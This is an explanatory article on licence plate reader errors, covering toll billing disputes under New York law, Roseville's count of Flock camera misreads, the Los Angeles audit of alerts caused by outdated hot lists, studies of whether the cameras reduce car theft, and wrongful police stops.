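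A misread can do more harm where drivers have to pay without receiving a bill. At the Dartford Crossing, east of London, drivers without an account pay online or by phone by midnight on the day after they cross. If a crossing appears unpaid, the operator sends a penalty notice to the car's registered keeper. If a camera misreads the plate of a driver who has paid, the payment no longer matches the crossing, and the keeper of the car whose number was recorded instead can receive a penalty for a journey they never made.

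### Who has to prove what

Section 2985 of New York's Public Authorities Law, published by the New York State Senate as *Owner liability for failure of operator to comply with toll collection regulations* (2024), makes a car's registered owner liable for an unpaid toll if someone drove the car with the owner's permission. The toll authority therefore does not have to show who was driving. An employee inspects the photographs and signs a sworn certificate. The certificate is prima facie evidence, so a tribunal will accept its contents as true unless the owner produces evidence against them, in which case the tribunal decides which account is more likely.

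The owner's best defence against an ordinary misread is the photograph, which the authority must make available in the proceedings. Under Section 2985, people can escape liability by showing that they did not own the vehicle at the time, so someone billed for a stranger's car can use this defence. The section also provides defences for owners of stolen cars and for leasing companies that name the customer. It has no separate rule for copied plates, but an owner can still argue that the car in the picture is not theirs.

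Maryland's auditors examined the photographs behind 37 charges to customers who had paid $20 for a year of unlimited trips over the Hatem Bridge. In 11 cases, the photograph didn't show clearly whether the customer had mounted the tag properly. Since each plate belonged to a registered account, the auditors argued that the agency should have had to prove the customer's mistake before charging a toll.

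Someone who never replies to the notice has a much weaker position, because section 2985 treats failure to contest it in time as an admission of liability, and the authority can obtain a default judgment. The authority's routine record of mailing the notice is prima facie evidence that it did so. The Comptroller's auditors looked at 48 Thruway bills and late notices and found that 25 had been undeliverable, CNYBJ reported. Of these, 21 were for New York and Massachusetts plates, and the Authority's contractor kept sending mail to the same addresses. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens, but drivers whose mail is undeliverable can be held liable without knowing that a notice was sent.

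Another New York law, the State Senate's *Payment of tolls under the tolls by mail program* (2024), would require every toll bill to include an image of the plate and a link to photographs of each trip. Operators would have to decide disputes in writing within 45 days and could not report toll debts to credit agencies. However, the law takes effect only if New Jersey enacts an equivalent one.

### How a small toll grows

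The penalties in section 2985 depend little on the size of the toll. For a first violation, the maximum is $50 or twice the toll, whichever is greater. It rises to $100 or five times the toll for a second violation within 18 months, and to $150 or ten times the toll for each one after that. On a 67-cent toll, the first penalty could be about 75 times the amount owed. Three such tolls, totaling $2.01, could lead to $300 in penalties.

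These are upper limits, and the Authority often settles for less. Of the 50 cases the Comptroller's auditors reviewed, 20 were toll-related cases handled by the Authority's Toll Payer Advocate, an office that helps customers with disputes. In 12 of those 20, the office reduced fees by more than its guidelines allowed, without documenting why. The Authority is entitled to make such reductions, but if it doesn't record the reasons, two drivers with the same problem may pay very different amounts, and drivers who know to ask for a reduction will probably pay less than those who don't.

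Many people will pay a wrong bill of a few dollars because contesting it isn't worth the time. The number of successful disputes therefore understates the number of wrong bills, and an operator that relies on complaints to find errors will miss most of the small ones. Delays also make bills harder to dispute. Before April 2021, Maryland took an average of 279 days to post a toll to a customer's account, and few drivers remember where they were on a particular afternoon nine months earlier. The average later fell to 20 days.

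Long (2026), in *Lawmakers, officials push state to ‘End the Toll Trap’ for motorists*, covered a campaign over toll fees that New York officials launched. A New York State Senate bill, the *Toll payer protection act* (2025), would cap the charge on a second notice at $5 and set the penalty on a third at $25 or twice the toll, whichever is greater. If the operator sent a notice late, the driver would owe nothing. Operators would also have to publish how many disputes drivers won each year and why. The public would then have a yearly count of bills cancelled because of misreads, but not of wrong bills that people paid anyway.

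### What happens to the records

A toll gantry records every passing vehicle's location, much as a police camera does, but New York restricts toll images more tightly. Under section 2985, only the toll authority may use the photographs, and only to enforce tolls. The authority can't make them public, and no court can use them in a case about anything else. Read literally, the section prevents the police from using a toll photograph to place a suspect on a bridge.

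The protection covers recorded images but not the log of times and places that a transponder creates, and most Thruway drivers use a transponder. Section 2985 also bars operators from giving account holders' names and addresses to companies for commercial use without consent, but that rule does not mention people who receive bills by mail. The proposed Toll Payer Protection Act would extend the rule to them and would also bind contractors. Neither the current section nor the bill sets a retention period for the images.

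New Jersey gives criminal investigators more access to toll images. Under its toll enforcement law, reproduced in FindLaw's *New Jersey Statutes Title 32. Interstate and Port Authorities and Commissions*, the images are not public records, but a grand jury can subpoena them and a court can order their release in a criminal matter. They are inadmissible in civil cases unrelated to tolls, so a lawyer could not use them in a divorce to show where a spouse had been.

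Transponders can also be read away from toll points. By July 2014, the NYCLU, New York's branch of the ACLU, had counted 149 E-ZPass readers that agencies used to measure traffic speeds around New York City. A year earlier, 43 readers were recording 250,000 completed journeys a day. The agencies said the system scrambled identifying information, but the NYCLU called their privacy policies vague. A driver who gets a tag to avoid the higher rate for plate billing may therefore be tracked on roads that charge no toll.

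## Roseville, California: why most alerts were wrong

A police camera that misreads a plate can send officers after the wrong car, whereas a misread on a toll road usually costs the wrong driver a few dollars. Police in Roseville, a suburb of Sacramento, are among the few who have counted such misreads and published the result. They have used cameras from Flock Safety since 2021, according to CBS News. In 2023 and 2024, the cameras sent them 1,427 alerts for vehicles listed as stolen or linked to a felony. The department found that the software had misread the plate in 1,011 of these alerts, or 71%. The other 416 were correct, a precision of 29%. No misread led to a stop or an arrest.

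The department produced these figures itself, but the number of misreads is credible because anyone can spot a misread by comparing the photograph with the text, and the police had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a system they still use. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the count, because the department deletes its plate-reader data after 60 days. The 416 correct alerts are an upper limit on the number of cars that were actually wanted, since a camera can correctly read a plate that should no longer be on the list, as often happened in Los Angeles.

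### How 93% accuracy can produce mostly false alerts

Roseville police found that 71% of alerts from Flock's cameras were misreads. Techdirt's headline, *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time*, wrongly applies that figure to all reads. Alerts are a tiny, unrepresentative sample of reads, so the police finding does not contradict Flock's claim, reported in the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026), that its cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates that pass them.

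An example with invented numbers shows how both figures can be true. Suppose the cameras make a million reads, and 20 of the cars are on the hot list. The software gets 7% of reads wrong, and one in 1,500 of those misreads happens to match a listed plate.

The software reads 93% of the 20 wanted cars correctly, which gives about 19 true alerts. It also misreads other cars' plates about 70,000 times. One in 1,500 of those misreads matches a plate on the wanted list, which gives about 47 false alerts. So 47 of the 66 alerts the police receive, or 71%, are false. The software also reads about 930,000 ordinary plates correctly, but these produce no alerts, so the officers who respond to alerts never see them.

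In general, if *w* is the share of cars that are wanted, *m* the share of reads that are wrong, and *k* the chance that a misread matches a listed plate, then for small *w*:

false alerts / true alerts ≈ (m × k) / (w × (1 − m))

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 47 | 71% |
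| 3.5% of reads are wrong | 19 | 23 | 55% |
| 1% of reads are wrong | 20 | 7 | 26% |
| 40 cars are wanted | 37 | 47 | 56% |
| 5 cars are wanted | 5 | 47 | 90% |
| One misread in 3,000 matches the list | 19 | 23 | 55% |
| One misread in 150 matches the list | 19 | 467 | 96% |

Halving the misread rate, halving the chance of a match and doubling the number of wanted cars all have nearly the same effect on the share of alerts that are wrong, so which matters most depends on how much each can vary in practice. Misread rates might range from 1% to 15%, depending on the camera. The chance of a match could vary far more, because it depends on the length of the hot list and on how strictly the software compares plates.

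Most California cars have a plate with one digit, three letters and three more digits, a format that allows about 176 million combinations. If misreads were spread evenly over these and the hot list held 100,000 such plates, about one misread in 1,760 would match a plate on the list. Doubling the list would double the false alerts. It would add few true alerts if the extra cars were stolen at the other end of the state and never came near Roseville.

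Partial matching can also cause wrong alerts, because part of a plate number can match many cars even when the software reads every character correctly. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, quotes an explanation that Flock sends alerts on partial matches because police sometimes have only part of a plate.

*Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by Red Banyan, a public relations firm that advises technology companies, reaches 71% with very different numbers. Its hypothetical example has 1,000 wanted cars and 2,500 false matches in a million reads. Because such different assumptions give the same answer, nobody can calculate the cameras' misread rate from the 71% alone. That would require at least the total number of reads, which the department's published count does not include.

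Flock's 93% figure is also ambiguous. Cameras that fail to "accurately capture" seven plates in 100 might misread all seven, or miss some of them completely. The Institute for Justice assumes all seven are misread when it calculates that Flock's 20 billion monthly reads must include well over a billion inaccurate ones. But a missed plate produces no text, so it can't match a hot list. If the cameras missed two of the seven and misread five, the example would give 34 false alerts instead of 47, and 64% of alerts would be false. If they missed all seven, there would be no false alerts of this kind. The 7% in the example is therefore the highest misread rate consistent with Flock's claim, though Roseville's cameras may have been less accurate than Flock claims.

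### One car, many false alerts

Most drivers have almost no chance of causing a false alert, because no listed plate closely resembles theirs. A few have a plate that differs from a listed one by a single look-alike character, so confusing those two characters is enough to trigger a false alert. The example leaves out this difference by giving every misread the same small chance of matching the list.

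Roseville had at least one such driver. The cameras misread the same plate at least six times, each time reading a 9 as an 8, and a police supervisor joked about having memorised it, according to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026). The records also showed a 3 read as a 2, a 1 as a 4 and an N as a V, and no format rule would catch any of these errors.

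A small number of such cars could have produced all the false alerts. Suppose a commuter passes the same camera twice on each of 250 working days a year, and the software misreads the 9 as an 8 once in every 50 passes. That driver would set off ten false alerts a year for as long as the similar plate stayed on the list. About 50 such drivers would account for all 1,011 misreads in two years. The true number of drivers is probably higher, since many cars will have triggered only one or two alerts, but it is certainly lower than 1,011.

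This clustering makes some false alerts easy to predict but hard to suppress safely. In The Drive's *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, describes a feature that lets a police department turn off alerts for a particular listed plate. If Roseville did that for the plate with the 8, it would stop the false alerts but also miss the stolen car. Officers who learn to ignore the alert create the same risk. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* raises the possibility that a thief could take the innocent driver's car. The cameras might keep reading its 9 as an 8, and the police would keep ignoring the alert.

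A better remedy might be to compare the cars as well as the plates. Flock's cameras also record a vehicle's make and colour, so the software could hold back an alert if the listed car is a white Ford and the photograph shows a blue Honda. That would work only if the software recognised cars reliably, and a 2021 test by the research firm IPVM found that Flock's readers regularly got the type and make wrong, according to Techdirt.

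### Flock's explanation

A Flock spokeswoman said a "particularly unique deployment" requested by the city had contributed to the misreads. The cameras photograph only the backs of vehicles because Roseville did not want to record faces. According to Flock, they were also older models, mounted higher and farther from traffic than the company usually recommends.

The camera's height and distance are plausible causes. A distant plate covers fewer pixels, and a high camera captures it at a steeper angle. Software can correct the angle but cannot restore strokes too small to record, such as the short one that distinguishes an 8 from a 9. The rear view is a weaker excuse, because many American states issue only a rear plate, so any reader sold across the country has to read plates from behind.

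The explanation also does not make clear why the problem lasted. Jalopnik points out that Flock installs and maintains its own equipment, and asks why the company did not replace or move the old cameras. It adds that the software should recognise when the edge of a picture cuts off part of a plate, and discard the read. According to Techdirt, Roseville's cameras apparently guessed instead.

Jon Polly, a security consultant interviewed in Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, thinks the problem goes beyond one city. Polly says Flock uses fairly ordinary surveillance cameras, which depend heavily on light and weather and can't capture fast vehicles accurately. In Polly's view, they suit the entrance to a neighbourhood, but a motorway needs specialised equipment. Roseville had ten cameras at traffic lights when CBS News reported on them, so speed may have been less of a problem there than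 distance.

Flock says that the cameras' performance in Roseville has improved significantly. The police department disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. Red Banyan reports that in April 2025 a police supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong. That error rate is worse than the average for 2023 and 2024, but it covers only one week, probably one bad enough to prompt a complaint, and it doesn't show what has happened since. A second count by the same method would resolve the dispute.

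Police also complained about plates that the cameras missed. In at least two cases, suspects drove through the network without the cameras getting a usable picture of their plates, according to Techdirt. A Flock product manager wrote to the department that he was "writing code as we speak" for a system that would detect missed cars, so that the company would not have to rely on customers to report them. Police can identify a false alert by checking its photograph, but they discover a missed car only if they already know that it went past. They therefore can't tell from the 416 correct alerts what share of the wanted cars the system found.

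The department stresses that the 71% applies to alerts, not to searches, in which an officer looks up a plate in the stored reads. Searches are the more common use, and most of their results will not be false, but misreads affect them too. If the software stores a 9 on a suspect's plate as an 8, an officer who searches for the correct plate may not find that sighting.

### From alert to traffic stop

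False alerts did not lead to stops in Roseville because the department requires several checks. A dispatcher first compares the photograph with the listed plate, which should expose most misreads within seconds. The dispatcher then asks the agency that listed the plate whether it still wants the car, because the photograph can't show whether the listing is outdated.

If the plate appears to match, officers search the area where the camera recorded the car. When they find the car, they must read the plate themselves and say the number to the dispatcher. This gives the dispatcher a chance to notice a difference that an officer expecting a match might miss. Officers can stop the car only after the department confirms that it is still linked to an active criminal violation. Under department policy, an alert can never be the only justification for a stop.

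Checking alerts takes little time at Roseville's volume of about two a day. If a dispatcher needed one minute to reject each misread, rejecting all 1,011 would have taken about 17 hours over two years. At ten minutes each, it would have taken about 170 hours.

Checking every alert takes far more staff time in larger cities. Oakland's Flock cameras produced more than 1.09 million hot-list alerts in 2025, or about 3,000 a day, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. Spending one minute on each would take roughly 18,000 hours a year, the work of about nine full-time employees, not counting calls to other agencies. Oakland's officers reportedly left some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off because there were so many. A department with this problem could shorten its hot list, which would reduce both the false alerts and the work.

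Checking an alert also takes time. A call to another agency might take five minutes, and a car going 30 mph travels two and a half miles in that time. Some thieves will get away because of this, but an officer who skips the call may stop an owner whose stolen car the police returned months ago.

The procedure depends on a legible photograph, an answer from the other agency based on accurate records, and people who keep looking carefully. A dispatcher who finds that seven alerts in ten are wrong may start to dismiss them all. If nearly all alerts were right, dispatchers might instead stop checking and let the rare misread through, so the human check would still be needed even with better software.

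The risk a wrong alert poses to a driver depends partly on local policy. California does not require officers to verify an alert before a stop. Jalopnik, citing the Policing Project at New York University's law school, lists six states that do: Kentucky, Montana, New Hampshire, Oregon, Virginia and Washington. A driver whose plate has a 9 that looks like an 8 is fairly safe in Roseville but may be less so in another town. Officers elsewhere have stopped people at gunpoint after similar misreads.

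Carscoops reports that Roseville still uses Flock and says the cameras have helped solve crimes that might otherwise have gone unsolved. The 416 correct alerts amount to about four a week, which may well be worth a few minutes of a dispatcher's time each day. The local argument is about privacy as well as accuracy. In October 2026 residents attended a public forum about the cameras organised by a group called Deflock Roseville, according to CBS News' *Roseville residents raise privacy concerns over Flock license plate reader cameras*.

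### What Flock would have to publish

Flock has given several accuracy figures that are hard to reconcile. Besides the 93%, Red Banyan lists three for "optimal" conditions: the cameras capture more than 98% of plates, and the software correctly reads more than 96% of characters and identifies more than 97% of issuing states. If a plate has seven characters and errors are independent, at these minimums the system would get everything right for only about 71% of passing cars (0.98 × 0.96⁷ × 0.97), which matches Roseville's 71% by coincidence.

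If errors cluster on difficult plates, as in the Brazilian tests, the real figure should be above 71% but probably below 93%. Flock's character accuracy may be well above its stated minimum of 96%.

The company makes much bolder claims about alerts. Its website says that police flag only nine in a million alerts as inaccurate, a figure that Security Management could not verify. Langley told The Drive that officers question fewer than one in a million. At nine in a million, it would take about 112 million alerts to produce Roseville's 1,011 misreads, but the city received only 1,427 alerts. The most likely explanation is that Flock counts only the errors that officers report through a particular channel. An officer who sees the mistake in a photograph and moves on may never report it.

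Langley also said that Flock withholds an alert if the software's confidence score for even one character is too low, for example 80% for the last character and 99% for the others. He declined to give the threshold. If the same rule applied in Roseville in 2023 and 2024, the software gave high confidence scores to more than a thousand wrong reads. That would fit Wojcik and colleagues' finding that recognisers often assign high scores to their mistakes.

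For buyers to judge its accuracy, Flock would first have to report missed and misread plates separately, as British standards do. The two British minimums for fixed cameras also combine to about 93%, but a buyer can tell that a camera meeting them misreads at most 5% of the plates it captures. For the test, a person would have to list every plate in continuous video, because the system's own records omit the cars it missed. Flock would also have to score whole plates, state the sample size and give separate results for each camera model, at different heights and distances, by day and night and in rain. Roseville could then have seen in advance how much its choice of camera position would reduce accuracy.

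Police would also need to know what share of alerts are correct in other departments. To allow comparison, each department's figure should come with its number of reads, the length of its hot list, its rules for partial matches and its confidence threshold. Flock could collect the accuracy figures by asking officers to mark every alert as right or wrong, instead of counting unmarked alerts as correct. Hardly anyone publishes such data. The Institute for Justice found only one place that issued regular error reports, Oak Park in Illinois, which ended its Flock contract in August 2025.

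Outsiders would need to be able to repeat the tests. In its 2021 test, IPVM found that Flock's readers named the wrong state in about one read in ten. It says Flock then blocked it from buying cameras and would not respond when it asked to test them with a police agency or a community. The readers may have improved a great deal since 2021, but a police department choosing a system still has to rely mainly on the seller's figures or, as Roseville did, count the errors after installing the cameras.

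## Los Angeles: alerts from correct reads and outdated records

Most of Roseville's false alerts came from misreads, but an alert can also be false when the camera reads the plate correctly and the hot list is out of date. *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) contains one of the few published counts of such cases. The review is by the Office of the Inspector General of the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). The office's auditors examined how officers responded to alerts in August and September 2025.

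When the report came out on 10 July 2026, about 1,500 patrol cars had an Axon plate reader built into their video system. About 140 of these cars also had a Motorola Solutions reader on the roof. Another 298 cameras stood on poles (160 from Motorola and 138 from Flock), and seven more were on trailers. The department's cameras made 210,568,103 reads in the two months, or about 3.5 million a day.

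The auditors could trace the outcomes of only some alerts. Axon's software lets an officer confirm that a read is correct and choose an outcome from a menu, such as a felony arrest or "not stolen". It had logged about 50,180 alerts for only 5,911 different plates, as many alerts were repeats. For example, if five patrol cars drive to the same scene, all five cameras may read the wanted plate.

### What officers did about the alerts

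| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| "No action taken", chosen by the officer or recorded by default | 4,575 |
| Plate confirmed, but the outcome logged was inaccurate | 1,182 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 337 |
| Plate read correctly, but the car was not stolen | 161 |
| Stops that led to arrests | 68 (74 people) |
| Stolen plates found on cars not reported stolen | 24 |
| Pursuits | 9 |

These figures add up to more than 5,911, so some plates must appear in more than one row. At least 49 of the arrests were for stealing a car or taking it without the owner's consent. All nine pursuits ended with the suspects in custody.

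Officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of the 68 stops that led to arrests. In a high-risk stop, they typically call for other units and a helicopter, draw their weapons, take cover behind their own car and order everyone out of the suspect's car. The alert doesn't immediately show why a plate is on the list, so officers look up the plate and use what they learn to decide whether to use these tactics.

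More than three-quarters of the plates led to no recorded action. Officers don't have to respond to an alert, and they may be out of the car, busy with another call or unable to turn round safely. But "no action taken" is also the software's default, so an officer who stopped a driver, apologised and left without using the menu would be recorded the same way as one who never heard the alert. The menu also accepts only one choice, so the log can't record both an arrest and a recovered car from a single stop.

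The log has no outcomes for alerts from the roof-mounted cameras, but every car with a roof camera also has an Axon one, and their views partly overlap. A more serious gap is that the auditors didn't report how many reads officers had marked as wrong. Without that number, nobody can compare alert precision in Los Angeles with Roseville's 29%.

### Where "one in three" comes from

After the audit, some news outlets reported that the alerts were wrong about a third of the time. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* gives an error rate of 32.3%, which comes from comparing the 161 cars that were not stolen with the 337 that were:

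161 / (161 + 337) = 32.3%

This error rate applies only to the small group of cars that officers investigated and found to be either stolen or not. The 161 amount to 2.7% of the 5,911 plates, but that is a minimum, because officers apparently never investigated most of the others.

Even for the small group, the true rate could be higher or lower than 32.3%. If the 68 stops that led to arrests were separate from the 337 recoveries, including them would lower the rate to 28%. But the log may miss a larger share of the innocent cars than of the stolen ones, because a recovered car generates paperwork, while an officer who finds nothing wrong has little reason to open the menu.

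Many reports also blamed Flock for alerts that came from Axon's system in patrol cars. Straight Arrow News attributes the errors to Flock's software, and The Record's *LAPD sidelines relationship with license-plate reader company Flock Safety* says Flock wrongly identified the 161 vehicles as stolen. Biometric Update's *LAPD's withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* is more accurate, noting that the LAPD's cameras came from several vendors and that Flock alone should not get the blame. The confusion is understandable because officers searched Axon's stored reads through Flock's application, and the LAPD's agreement with Flock expired the day after the audit came out. In any case, the cameras had read these 161 plates correctly.

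The headline of 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* also goes beyond the audit. The article says that police pulled over 161 innocent people, but the auditors wrote only that "subsequent investigations determined the vehicles were not stolen". An investigation could be a traffic stop, a database check from the police car, or a look at a parked car. The auditors reviewed body-camera video only for stops that led to arrests, so they could not say how many innocent drivers the police stopped or held at gunpoint. The number is probably well above zero, because officers often treat a stolen-car alert as dangerous.

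### How a recovered car stays on the list

The department's cameras compare each read with hot lists in three databases, which follow different rules:

| Database | Who adds and removes plates | Automatic expiry |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Justice | The police force that made the entry | None |
| LAPD | The LAPD | Three days for manual entries |
| Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department | The Sheriff's Department | None |

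The state database lists stolen cars. A civilian unit of the LAPD, staffed around the clock, adds cars stolen in the city and removes them once they are found. The unit can't remove entries made by other police forces.

Suppose a driver in Long Beach reports a car stolen, then finds it a week later parked two streets away. The plate stays on the stolen-car list until the owner tells the Long Beach police and they delete it. If the owner drives through Los Angeles before then, a patrol car's camera will read the plate correctly and send an alert for a stolen car. A similar alert can occur when one force recovers a car and is slow to tell the force that listed it.

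Deleting the entry may not stop the alerts immediately, because a plate reader may use an older copy of the list. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) System* (2009), an early directive to deputies, says the copy of the state's stolen-vehicle data was updated three times a day and the county warrant data twice. If the stolen-vehicle updates were evenly spaced, a cleared car could have kept setting off alerts for up to eight hours. A later version, *09-004 Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) System*, gives no update intervals in its warning, but it still tells deputies to allow for outdated information and confirm an alert before acting.

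Some entries have no obvious end date. Under the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *5-09/550.50*, deputies can ask to add the plates of crime suspects and fugitives, as well as those of gang members and their associates, if their unit commander agrees. A stolen car's entry becomes outdated when the owner gets the car back, but there is no comparable event for a gang member's associate, so somebody has to review the entry and decide whether it still serves a purpose.

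Checking the alert before a stop catches only some of these errors. If the patrol car has an old copy of the list, an officer who queries the state database will see that the entry has been removed. If nobody has deleted the entry, the database will still wrongly list the car as stolen. Calling the force that listed the car, as Roseville requires, can catch this error if that force knows the car has been recovered. If the owner has not reported the recovery, officers will learn of it only from the driver, so the outcome depends on how they approach the car.

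The audit quotes an LAPD policy that officers "shall attempt to verify" a record before a stop. *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (MyNewsLA, 2026) reports that an LAPD commander, Randy Goddard, described a stricter rule to a city council committee in October 2026. Goddard said that an alert is not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, and that officers must confirm the car's status through an independent source. That rule would prevent more wrongful stops if "independent" means calling the police force that entered the record, because a second query to the same database would repeat the error.

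In its reply to the audit, quoted by 404 Media, the LAPD said that such cases generally result from delays outside its control, caused by other forces or by owners who don't report that they have their car back. This is plausible, but the auditors did not break down the 161 alerts by the force that made the entry, so some may have come from the LAPD's own entries, which its staff are responsible for removing.

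Automatic expiry would limit how long an error could last, but a three-day limit like the one on the LAPD's manual entries would also remove the entries for many cars that are still missing. A 28-day review like Britain's would remove forgotten entries, but it would do little for an owner who drives home the day after finding the car.

### The contracts and the end of the Flock agreement

The auditors also examined the department's agreements with its three suppliers. They found the most detailed protections in Motorola's contract, which bars the company from giving data to anyone outside the LAPD without written permission and lets the department audit the company's security once a year. Axon's contract makes the LAPD the sole owner of its data but lacks specific terms on retention, searches and sharing with other police forces.

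Flock's 2023 agreement let the company keep the rights to the recordings and use them for any purpose. A second agreement covered 50 cameras that Flock lent the city after the Palisades Fire of January 2025. It gave the LAPD ownership of the data, but allowed Flock to analyse anonymised data to improve its products and had no provisions for data breaches that Flock caused. The space for the City Attorney's approval was blank on the department's copy.

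Axon's system could not search for a plate number, so officers searched its reads through Flock's application. The LAPD had no written agreement with either company on how to secure the data in that application, and the auditors could not determine what access Flock had to reads from about 1,500 patrol cars. California's state auditor had recommended in 2020 that the department add data safeguards to its contracts.

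The LAPD's main agreement with Flock expired on 11 July 2026, as Percy (2026) reported in *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections*. The department cited privacy, security and data ownership, not false alerts. It had already faced questions about federal access to the data. Flock said the decision surprised it and blamed "misconceptions". According to Rogelberg (2026), in *LAPD was one of Flock Safety's biggest government customers*, the LAPD wanted a new contract that would give it ownership of everything the cameras collected and bar Flock from sharing the data or training AI on it.

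MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026) reported that the Police Commission approved the auditors' recommendations on 14 July. These included a halt to new cameras and contracts until the city had heard from the public and reassessed its suppliers. The auditors also recommended yearly audits of who uses the data and a standard way to record every stop that begins with an alert.

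Ten weeks later, the commission approved a free three-month trial of 30 Axon cameras on streetlights, under rules that LAPD officials called more restrictive. In October the city council voted 9–6 to veto the trial, one vote short of the ten needed, according to Rainey's *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program* (2026). MyNewsLA's *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026) reported that Hugo Soto-Martinez, the councilman who led the opposition, wanted an independent audit of past use, oversight of data sharing and tighter limits on access. None of these demands dealt with outdated records, and changing suppliers won't fix those records if the new cameras use the same hot lists.

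### Do plate readers reduce crime?

Goddard told the commission in July that plate readers were "a proven public safety tool". The 337 recoveries, between five and six a day, benefited the owners, but they don't show how many of the cars the police would have found anyway, or whether thieves stole fewer cars because of the cameras. To answer those questions, researchers need to compare places with plate readers to similar places without them.

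The two strongest studies are randomised trials, both more than a decade old. In the first, Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University assigned patrols with plate readers to places where car theft was common. *Micro Places*, the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's summary of the trial, rates it very rigorous and lists the result as no evidence of an effect. The second, in Arizona, led to more recoveries and arrests but no fall in theft, according to an article in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank.

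Both trials tested readers on patrol cars, the type that produced the recoveries in the Los Angeles audit. The Arizona result suggests that these readers can help police find stolen cars without deterring thieves. But such trials can easily miss a small effect if they are short or cover places with little crime. In the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix*, researchers who ran another trial recommend longer studies in places with more crime, given how much police spend on the technology.

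Fixed cameras might deter thieves more, since they watch the same road all day. In the City Journal article, criminologists who used to be police officers summarise their 2026 working paper, which they believe is the first rigorous evaluation of fixed networks. They used one large vendor's records to find the month each of 216 police agencies switched on its first camera, and compared changes in crime at those agencies with changes at about 1,800 agencies of similar size.

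Over the following year, motor vehicle theft fell by about 11% relative to the comparison group. A town that would otherwise have had 500 thefts a year would have had about 445. Other property crime at the same agencies did not fall as much, which is some evidence that the cameras played a part and that the fall wasn't just a general drop in crime. The fall also lasted the full year, so it probably wasn't just a reaction to publicity about the new cameras.

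However, the agencies chose when to buy cameras, and the researchers acknowledge that departments often buy them as part of a wider effort against car theft. The extra patrols or detectives in such an effort could account for some of the fall. Thieves may also have moved to neighbouring towns, in which case the fall across the region was less than 11%.

The evidence on solving crimes is weaker. The clearance rate for vehicle theft, the share of cases that police solve, usually by an arrest, rose by about 16%. American police cleared only 8.2% of vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023, and a 16% rise from that level would bring the rate to about 9.5%. The rise also began in the months before the cameras officially went live, so they can't have caused all of it.

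The researchers found no detectable increase in the share of stolen cars that owners got back, but recovered cars typically turned up about six hours sooner. A camera can help only if the stolen car passes it with a readable plate that is already on a hot list, and an officer is free to respond. Most recovered cars turn up in other ways, such as when the owner finds them or someone reports them abandoned.

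Flock publishes comparisons of crime in places with and without its cameras. The City Journal article gives these little weight, because a city with a crime problem has more reason to buy cameras. A simple comparison can't separate the cameras' effect from the conditions that led the city to buy them.

Lum, Koper and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing*, reviewed many tests of plate readers and concluded that their effect depends heavily on how police use them. In their view, nobody can judge whether the readers are worth the money until forces link them to a system for choosing targets, testing tactics and tracking results. The LAPD could not have done this with its 2025 records, which listed inaction by default and gave an inaccurate outcome for a fifth of the plates.

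### Stops in Oak Park

Oak Park, a village next to Chicago, kept better records of its stops. Its Flock cameras used hot lists from sources such as the FBI's national database and the Illinois police database, according to the village's *Automated License Plate Readers*. The police gave a citizens' oversight committee data on all stops, according to the village's *Usage of Automatic License Plate Readers (ALPR)* (2025).

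In a typical reporting period, the village's police released the driver because of data problems in a third or more of the stops that followed an alert, according to the Institute for Justice. This resembles the Los Angeles figure but is easier to interpret, because every case was an actual traffic stop. The institute opposes the cameras, but the numbers come from the village's own reports. A village makes far fewer of these stops than a city, so the share could vary considerably between periods.

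In 2025 the oversight board found no evidence that the cameras had played a meaningful role in any criminal investigation in Oak Park since their installation in 2022. This is compatible with the working paper's average fall of 11% in car theft across 216 agencies, which could include some places where the cameras achieved nothing. A place where few stolen cars pass the cameras would be a likely example, and drivers there would still risk being stopped because of an outdated record.

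## Drivers stopped or jailed after a plate-reader error

Oak Park's police reported their mistaken stops, but elsewhere such stops mostly become public when a driver talks to a reporter or sues. The Institute for Justice searched media reports and court records for these stops, building on earlier tallies by CBS News and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The institute's July 2026 analysis found at least 27 cases since 2018, most of them since 2023. About a third began with a machine error, usually a misread, and the rest with a human error, such as a wrong entry on a hot list. In nearly two-thirds of the cases, officers pointed guns at innocent people before discovering the mistake.

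The list has since grown to 37 entries, although one of them is Roseville's count of misreads, which led to no stops. Flock's cameras account for 29 entries, perhaps only because the company is the largest supplier.

The true number of wrongful stops is probably much higher. The institute counted only cases involving fixed cameras and left out stops prompted by readers on patrol cars, which produced the 161 alerts in Los Angeles for cars that were not stolen. Drivers who are released within minutes with an apology also have little reason to call a lawyer. The institute represents residents who are suing San Jose and Norfolk over their cameras, so it has a motive to look for errors, but police have acknowledged many of the mistakes it lists.

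Like the institute's database of abuses, the list can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it omits stops made correctly. Guns also probably feature in a larger share of the listed cases than of wrongful stops in general. Suppose police wrongly stop 1,000 drivers, 100 of them at gunpoint. If the press reports one in five of the gunpoint stops and one in 90 of the others, a list compiled from news stories will contain 20 gunpoint stops and 10 others. Guns will feature in two-thirds of the listed cases but only a tenth of all the wrongful stops.

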